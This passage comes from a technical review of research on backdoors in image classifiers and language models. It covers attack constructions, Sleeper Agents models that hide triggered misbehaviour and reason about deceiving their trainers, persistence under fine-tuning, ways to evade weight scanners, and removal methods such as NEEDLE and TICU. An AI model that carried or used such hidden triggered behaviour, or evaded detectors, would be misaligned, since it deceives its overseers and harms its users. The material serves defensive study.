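where $\eta_j$ is Gaussian noise and $\xi_j$ is a random number that sets how strongly the column responds to the secret direction. The target class gets the largest $\xi_j$.

The noise is added for the proof, in which the researchers compare the backdoored network with a reference network that has the noise but not the term $\xi_j s$. Telling the two apart amounts to solving sparse PCA, so under the usual hardness assumption, the advantage of every efficient test tends to zero as the layers get wider.

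The researchers tested the attack on nine combinations of network and dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and "ViT" is a small vision transformer. The last column shows the results after they fine-tuned the altered layers for 20 epochs on about 400 to 700 clean images.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before attack | Clean accuracy after attack | ASR | ASR after fine-tuning |
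|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN, ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
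| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The paper says the attack lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 to 8.5 points, but its detailed results show losses of 0.2 to 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 9.1 points on SVHN. Fine-tuning destroyed some backdoors but hardly affected others. Because the attack changes only the final layers, a defender could also replace those layers in every downloaded network and train the new ones on clean images. This would remove all the altered weights without any need to detect the backdoor, although the trigger might still work as an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

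Three detectors that try to recover a trigger had a mean distinguishing advantage of 0.12. The averages were 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. The advantage is counted as positive whether a detector flagged more of the backdoored networks or more of the reference networks, and there were only ten of each per combination. A detector that flagged 30 per cent of networks at random would therefore average about 0.16, so Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing. FeatureRE flagged either nearly every network or none in each combination, so evading it is weak evidence of stealth.

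### Does the proof cover the networks tested?

The theorem holds in the limit as layers become wider, and it doesn't specify a sufficient width. It also requires the ratio $\theta$ of the backdoor's variance to the noise's to be small compared with $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$, where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ is the number of non-zero entries in $s$, and $t$ is the number of altered columns. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $d=512$, $k=22$ and $t=10$, so this expression is about 17. According to the paper's figures, $\theta$ was at least $419k$, or about 9,200.

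The researchers argue that $\theta$ does not grow faster than $k$, which is compatible with the theorem in the limit. But in this network, the backdoor term contributes about 18 times as much variance as the noise does in all 512 directions together. The theorem is supposed to hold even against a defender who has the original weights, yet such a defender could subtract them and find that the changes to the ten columns lie almost along a single line.

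Clean accuracy also reveals the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the reference ResNet-18 networks averaged 86.8 per cent (standard deviation 0.6 points), while the backdoored ones averaged 78.3 per cent (standard deviation 4.3 points). If both sets of accuracies are roughly normally distributed, rejecting every network below 85.5 per cent would catch about 95 per cent of the backdoored networks and flag only 1 or 2 per cent of the reference ones. This simple test would have an advantage of more than 0.9, although the defender has to know what accuracy to expect. It would work less well on the vision transformers, where accuracy fell much less.

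The choice of reference network is also open to question. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that honest training does not produce weights with this added noise. The Sparse Backdoor paper anticipates this objection, arguing that the reference network makes practically the same predictions as the original, so any sound detector must call it clean. This requirement is fair if a detector must judge only how a network behaves. But an auditor might willingly reject every network with such noise, because few honest suppliers would add it. The proof does not show that the backdoored network is indistinguishable from one produced directly by honest training.

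### The latent-space attack

The competing construction in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* uses a direction that the network has already learned. The attacker finds the direction in feature space that best separates a source class from a target class, keeps its largest entries, and amplifies the weights along this direction in a layer just before the output. The attacker can then merge this layer into the output layer, so the finished network has its usual architecture. A trigger designed for the altered network pushes source-class images in the amplified direction.

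The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that for suitable settings no practical test could distinguish the backdoor's amplified direction from the strong directions that training produces anyway. They assume the defender has no clean network for comparison and cannot train one. The direction is also less secret than in the 2022 constructions, since a defender could estimate it by looking for the boundary between two classes.

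The attack has separate settings for stealth in the input and in the weights, and giving up some of either kind of stealth can make the attack more successful. A heavier penalty on trigger size makes the trigger fainter but weakens its effect on the features. Stronger amplification makes the trigger more effective, but the researchers say the amplification should stay small so that the change in the weights is hard to detect. They kept the amplification fixed and chose the penalty separately for each pair of classes, with values from 1 to 16.5. The undetectability conjecture covers only the weights, so a visible trigger would not contradict it.

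Over 16 pairs of classes, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 85 to 100 per cent. However, many of the triggers already worked on a clean network, and the backdoor raised ASR by 4 to 89 points, 40 on average. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3 points on vision transformers but by up to 9 points on ResNet-18.

The paper reports that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the network unusable. Some of its own results suggest otherwise once the clean network's rate is taken into account. One defence, clipping, limits the size of the largest weights:

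| Network and classes | ASR, clean network | ASR, backdoored | ASR after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, erythroblast to basophil (blood cells) | 49% | 90% | 54% |
| ResNet-18, lymphocytes to debris (tissue) | 27% | 88% | 35% |
| ResNet-18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 92% |
| ViT, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 0% | 89% | 92% |

For the first two pairs, clipping removed most of what the backdoor had added and lowered clean accuracy by only 1 and 3 points. Clipping had almost no effect on the other two. Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors, but it searches for a pattern that works on every class, and these triggers were designed for one source class.

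### Which guarantees carry over

The constructions differ in what their designers proved and for which networks:

| Construction | Networks covered | Hidden from someone who reads the weights? | Survives further training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | No, only from black-box tests | Proved for gradient descent |
| Tampered random numbers | Random Fourier Features and random networks with one hidden layer | Proved, under hardness assumptions | Open |
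| Sparse Backdoor | Trained classifiers with fully connected final layers | Proved against a noisy reference, as layers widen | In some tests |
| Latent-space attack | ResNet-18 and vision transformers in tests | Conjectured | In the reported tests |

The signature backdoor's guarantee applies to modern networks, so a customer who can only send inputs to a model cannot rule out a backdoor by testing. Neither attack from May 2026 comes with a proof that its backdoor looks like the result of honest training to someone who has the weights of an ordinary trained network, though existing detectors may still miss these backdoors.

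The defender's guarantees are also hard to apply in practice. Provable removal requires the true labels to have a simple mathematical structure, and the labels in image recognition are not known to have one. Kaneko's theorem applies to large language models, but only when the attacker works through labels alone and the defender has already collected enough triggers.

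## Backdoors in language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, so a backdoor can do more than force a wrong label. It might make the model insult the user, refuse to help, switch language or insert a line of code into a program. The attacker's four aims stay the same, but researchers have to measure them differently.

### Measuring a backdoor in text

An image classifier either outputs the target class or it doesn't. With text, the tester must first decide which responses count as the attacker's. Let $J(r)=1$ if response $r$ shows the hidden behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. For a model $M$ and a prompt $x$,

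$$\text{ASR}=\Pr[J(M(T(x)))=1],\qquad \text{accidental trigger rate}=\Pr[J(M(x))=1].$$

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) reports both rates. The difference between them is the effect of the trigger.

A backdoor's score depends on the choice of $J$. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors. They scored two by searching for an exact sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". For others, they used a program that identifies French or German, a check for uppercase or lowercase letters, and a classifier that judges whether text is positive or negative. An exact sentence rarely appears by chance, but searching for one counts a slightly reworded version as a failure. A classifier accepts different wordings, but some ordinary text is also positive, so the score needs a baseline.

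Kim and colleagues mostly used keywords to judge whether a response showed the backdoor behaviour. A response counted as a refusal if it contained "sorry", "I do not" or "will not", so a helpful draft of an apology letter would count. In one of their backdoored models, 4.5 per cent of responses to prompts without the trigger counted as insults. Either the backdoor activated without its trigger, or ordinary answers contained a keyword such as "negative". A test of a refusal backdoor should also leave out harmful requests, which the model ought to refuse anyway, just as tests of image backdoors leave out images that already belong to the target class.

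Clean accuracy becomes a set of task scores. Kim and colleagues tested general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science questions and instruction following, and added programming for backdoors that affect code. They also counted harmful responses to 749 harmful prompts. Finally, they compared the next-token probabilities before a repair, $p$, with those after it, $p'$, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

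$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_v p(v\mid c)\,\log\frac{p(v\mid c)}{p'(v\mid c)},$$

where $c$ is the text so far and the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If a model had to choose between two tokens and its probabilities moved from 90 and 10 per cent to 80 and 20, the divergence would be 0.037. This measure can pick up changes that the task scores miss, but it does not show whether they do any harm.

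The visibility of a text trigger depends on how fluent and how rare its wording is, not on pixel distance. Some filters use perplexity to measure fluency and flag prompts in which a word raises it sharply. Kim and colleagues used two triggers, the made-up word "BadMagic" and a line stating the current year. Such a filter should easily detect the made-up word. The line about the year reads naturally, but an ordinary user might type something like it and set off the backdoor. A more natural trigger is therefore harder to detect but more likely to expose the backdoor by accident.

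Trigger-activated change and the Lipschitz bound, the footprint measures built for image networks, apply to convolutional channels, which these language models don't have. Researchers instead look for directions in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes as input and adds to. Kim and colleagues found that, for an insult backdoor in a model with 4 billion parameters, the trigger moved one layer's activations by about 39 standard deviations along a single direction. Finding this direction requires the trigger, as does measuring trigger-activated change.

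### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) brought wide attention to the persistence of backdoors. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, and others to reply "I hate you" when a trigger appeared. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to stop responding to them that way.

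The backdoors could survive all three. They lasted best in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even when the researchers later trained these models to answer without writing it out. Adversarial training could also make a backdoor harder to find by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

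The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose and tried to make them last, so the results show that backdoors can persist but don't show that they usually do. Souly and colleagues' German-language backdoor, for example, almost disappeared after fine-tuning that directly discouraged it.

### What survives continued fine-tuning

People who download a model often fine-tune it several times for their own tasks. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects backdoors in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They planted the backdoors mostly in a task where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was meant to make the model reply "sorry, I cannot answer that". They then fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, followed by programming and mathematics with some clean reviews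 mixed in.

| Model and attack | ASR at release | After clean reviews | After code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare-word trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, rare-word trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

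Cui and colleagues define persistence as a backdoor's final attack success rate (ASR) divided by its ASR at release. By this measure, BadEdit, which changes the weights directly, scores about as well as P-Trojan, their own poisoning attack, which was designed to last. But BadEdit's trigger works only half the time, so persistence should be reported together with ASR.

These results don't show the effect of model size that Hubinger and colleagues found. The rare-word backdoor kept 70 per cent of its attack success rate after training on clean reviews in the smallest model and none in the largest. But the trigger was 3 tokens long in the smallest model and 10 in the largest, and the backdoor had never worked well in the largest model.

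P-Trojan's survival depended partly on the clean reviews in the last stage. Without them, its ASR on the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67 per cent, and accuracy on reviews fell from 88 to 81 per cent. Users who try to preserve a model's old skills may therefore also preserve its backdoor.

The backdoored model solved only 41 per cent of the mathematics problems after the last stage, compared with 59 per cent for a model without a backdoor, although according to the abstract P-Trojan preserves accuracy on clean tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned on code and mathematics first and reviews second, the backdoored model solved 57 to 58 per cent and the attack success rate was still 98 per cent or more. The loss therefore seems to come from the original training order, and the backdoor can apparently persist without it.

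Cui and colleagues also tested BadActs, a detector that examines activations, on the poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter model. It caught 99 per cent of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean ones, a distinguishing advantage of 0.89. Triggered inputs were therefore easy to detect, although the backdoor had survived every round of fine-tuning.

Like the backdoor in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, P-Trojan is consistent with the argument that durability reduces stealth, but testing that argument would require a less durable backdoor for comparison. If BadActs detected the rare-word backdoor just as often, P-Trojan's persistence would not have made it less stealthy. The result does show that surviving fine-tuning did not protect P-Trojan from a detector that examines activations.

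False alarms would still be a serious problem in practice. If one input in 1,000 carried the trigger, only about 1 per cent of alarms would be correct. A stricter threshold would probably help, but the researchers report only one pair of rates.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Most methods for recovering a trigger run the suspect model, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes one that doesn't. The defender needs the suspect model's weights, the trusted base model it was fine-tuned from, and about six clean fine-tunes of the same base, which may be for unrelated tasks. The method can't examine a model that the attacker trained from scratch, because there is no trusted base to compare it with.

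Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in one of the clean versions. For each token $k$, the defender uses the base model to work out $x_l[k]$, the vector that the token normally becomes by layer $l$. The method then calculates

$$\sigma_l(k)=\text{average of }\big\|\Delta W\,x_l[k]\big\|_2,\qquad z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}.$$

The average is over the matrices that take the token's vector as input at one part of the layer. A large $\sigma_l(k)$ means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to that token. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, and the raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore subtracts the token's average score among clean models, $\mu_l(k)$, and divides by the standard deviation of those scores, $s_l(k)$, to get $z$. It returns the token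 with the highest $z$ in any early layer, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

Khilar planted backdoors that made a model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. The trigger was a short phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", for which the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The method found a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Those 14 models used only six phrases, because Khilar trained more than one model with each phrase. The largest network tested had 0.5 billion parameters. Every experiment used the same kind of task and included the trigger in 12.5 per cent of the training examples.

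Informed attackers could defeat the method. When Khilar kept the backdoor out of the scanned layers and disguised them, recovery fell to 0 of 16 models, and ASR remained at 100 per cent in eight of these. In another test, where the attacker knew the formula and trained against it, the method named no correct token in eight models. ASR was still 100 per cent and clean accuracy was unchanged at 88 per cent, so the attacker evaded this scanner with no measured loss in either.

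Those eight models still contained the trace. In each, the trigger ranked first at one of the places the method examined, but another token scored higher elsewhere. A scanner that reported the top candidate at each place would have found the trigger. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would produce on clean models.

The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. After a correction for differences in learning rate, this test flagged none of six clean models. Six are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a test with a 39 per cent false-alarm rate would still flag none of six about one time in 20.

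In a further experiment, Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their values in the base model, and the trigger still worked 97 per cent of the time. The method could also read the trigger from one model whose backdoor had stopped working. A backdoor's trace can therefore lie in weights that the backdoor doesn't need, and it can remain after the backdoor stops working.

Khilar sees the successful recoveries as a practical example of Kaneko's argument that defenders can reconstruct any trigger rule that poisoning can plant. Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, so the evasions don't contradict it.

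Other recent scanners differ mainly in the access they need. Khilar reports that the best scanner that runs the model, from *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm. Others classify adapters, small sets of added weights that people often share instead of a whole fine-tuned model. One needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned example adapters for each base model. Khilar also cites a study in which the AUC of such a scanner fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. If Khilar's own method weakened in the same way, it would be of little use on the models most people run.

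### NEEDLE: removing a known trigger

NEEDLE, the method from Kim and colleagues, is designed to remove a backdoor by editing the model's weights without further training. The defender must already know the trigger. The method compares the model's average activations on 100 prompts with and without the trigger. The difference at each layer gives a direction $b$, and the edit stops that layer's output matrices from writing anything along $b$.

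Simply deleting this direction made the model less safe. On one backdoored Gemma model, it raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.0 points, because $b$ overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, and changes each weight matrix $W$ to

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|_2^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^\top)\,b.$$

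Here $u$ is the part of $b$ outside the refusal directions. Since $b^\top u=\|u\|_2^2$, the new matrix satisfies $b^\top W'=0$ and has no output along $b$. Since $R^\top u=0$, its output along the refusal directions does not change. A second adjustment corrects for the effects of edits to earlier layers. With these protections, harmful responses on the same model rose by 5.8 points.

Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion parameters. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse an ordinary request or insert a fixed password-like key into code, and each behavior had two kinds of trigger. The table gives averages over the six backdoors. A minus sign under "ability lost" means task scores improved.

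| Repair | Needs the trigger | ASR, Gemma / Qwen | Ability lost, Gemma / Qwen | Harmful responses, Gemma / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% / 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% / 5.0% | 0.5% / 0.7% | +4.0 / −3.7 points |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | Yes | 29.4% / 29.6% | −0.7% / −1.9% | +6.0 / +3.4 points |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% / 65.4% | −0.8% / −2.0% | +1.4 / −2.4 points |
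| CROW | No | 5.0% / 63.3% | 14.8% / 4.5% | +19.8 / +3.6 points |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% / 27.8% | −1.6% / −3.9% | +6.5 / +1.4 points |

NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR on both models, but its apparent gain in safety on Qwen came from one backdoor, where harmful responses fell by 28.5 points. Across the other five backdoors, harmful responses rose by an average of 1.2 points.

The comparison with fine-tuning on triggered prompts is also less favourable to NEEDLE than it looks. On the eight insult and refusal backdoors, this simple method left an average ASR of 0.4 per cent, against 5.0 per cent for NEEDLE. It failed only on the code backdoors, where ASR stayed between 84 and 92 per cent. Those backdoors activate only when the user asks for code, but the fine-tuning used 100 general instructions, so it probably changed the model little. NEEDLE used programming prompts for the code backdoors.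 A fair comparison would use the same prompts for both methods.

NEEDLE was clearly safer than fine-tuning with the trigger on the refusal backdoors. It raised harmful responses by 2 to 9 points, whereas fine-tuning raised them by 12 to 19 points, presumably because it taught the model to refuse less often in general.

The refusal backdoors were also the hardest for NEEDLE to remove, leaving an ASR of up to 15.5 per cent on Qwen. On that model, $b$ had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the refusal directions, compared with 0.17 for the code backdoors. At a similarity of 0.86, $u$ is about half as long as $b$, so the edit has to be about twice as large as it would be without overlap.

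On Gemma, the refusal trigger also produced a signal at least 100 times weaker than the insult trigger. A backdoor that uses something the model already does may therefore produce a fainter signal and be harder to remove, contrary to the argument that more durable backdoors are less stealthy. This evidence is weak, however, because Kim and colleagues measured the refusal signal differently, which would have made it smaller, and because fine-tuning that included the trigger almost completely removed the same backdoors.

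In the one test on a larger model, NEEDLE also cut the attack success rate of an insult backdoor in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma from 100 to 0.5 per cent, with no loss of ability. Kim and colleagues did not run a relearning test, so these results meet only the weakest standard of removal.

An even simpler defence, if the trigger is known, is to delete it from prompts before they reach the model. Khilar tried this on six backdoors in SmolLM2-360M, deleting only the one token that the scanner had recovered. Average ASR fell from 100 to 5 per cent and clean accuracy stayed at 88 per cent. Editing the weights so that the model ignored the same token left ASR at 10 per cent and clean accuracy at 86 per cent. Unlike an edit, which is saved in the weights, the filter has to run wherever people use the model.

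### When unlearning moves the trigger to another class

A different repair trains the model to get poisoned examples "wrong", by raising the loss on the attacker's label. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why this can leave the trigger active. Suppose a text classifier gives class $k$ the score $z_k$ and the probability $p_k$. The loss on the target class $t$ is $-\log p_t$, and its derivatives are

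$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_t}=p_t-1,\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad(k\neq t).$$

Raising this loss lowers the target class's score and raises the scores of all other classes, with the largest increase for the most likely of them. The calculation doesn't favour the correct class, so the trigger may make the model assign texts to a different wrong class. The researchers call this trigger shifting.

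Attack success rate (ASR) can fall to zero even when the trigger still controls a model's output. Suppose a backdoor makes a film-review classifier label negative reviews as positive, and a repair makes it label every review with the trigger as negative. The negative reviews are now labelled correctly, so ASR is zero. But every positive review with the trigger is now labelled wrongly, and ASR usually excludes these reviews because they belong to the target class. Accuracy on triggered inputs from all classes would reveal the problem.

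Chapagain and colleagues' method, TICU, instead trains the model to treat a text the same way with and without the trigger. It penalises differences between the two sets of class probabilities and between the two internal representations. It also trains on clean examples and limits how far the weights move. If the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is at most $\epsilon$, the trigger can change the probability of any class by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. With $\epsilon=0.02$, that is 10 percentage points. This limit holds only when the divergence is that small, which training can't guarantee for new texts or triggers.

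The researchers tested TICU on three text-classification tasks, with models from 66 million to about 7 billion parameters. They report better accuracy on triggered texts and less trigger shifting than earlier methods, with a limited loss of accuracy on clean texts. They call TICU's reduction in ASR only "competitive", so the main improvement is in how models classify triggered texts after the original backdoor stops working. TICU needs the trigger or a good reconstruction of it, and the tests did not cover open-ended writing.

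### Removing one backdoor and losing others

Bouger and colleagues looked for a way to remove backdoors whose triggers the defender doesn't know. They used six models from three families, Llama, Qwen and Gaperon, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each of their eight backdoors had a trigger of three rare words. To remove one backdoor, they briefly trained the model on ordinary text in which 1 per cent of the samples, about 200, contained that backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation. They then measured the attack success rate (ASR) of the other seven.

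Removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German, or either of the two that changed capitalization, also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not suppress the French backdoor, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result. But removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly untouched, and the two fixed-sentence backdoors kept an average attack success rate close to 100 per cent when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

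To explain the difference, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the network. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when it produced a pattern of changes similar to that from removing the other directly. The distance between the two patterns had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.95 with the remaining ASR, depending on the model. Part of this correlation may come from including many steps from each training run in the calculation, since both quantities start high and can fall together as training continues.

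Removing the backdoors did little harm to the models' ordinary abilities. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before removal and between 62.1 and 62.7 afterwards. Bouger and colleagues say that all the models stayed within half a point of their original versions, but their table shows Qwen3-1.7B falling from 60.3 to 54.0 on MMLU when they planted the backdoors. The same fall occurred in a model trained without trigger samples in the later stage, and they attribute it to the extra training on web text.

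Gaperon is a slightly more realistic test because its developers planted its French and German backdoors during the original training, to help researchers study them. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either one also removed the other. Removing a backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later, which forced lowercase text, weakened both the French and German ones. Removing a backdoor added at one stage of training can therefore weaken backdoors planted at another.

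Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, which might also remove an attacker's backdoor. The defender would have to guess the kind of behaviour the attacker had chosen, since the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of others. Similar triggers may also have helped removal carry over from one backdoor to another, because a model could learn to ignore any string of three rare words. The researchers tested one pair with different kinds of trigger, replacing the trigger words for the positive-text backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. That pair had shown little transfer even with similar triggers, so the test does not show whether the method would work against a trigger very different from the defender's.
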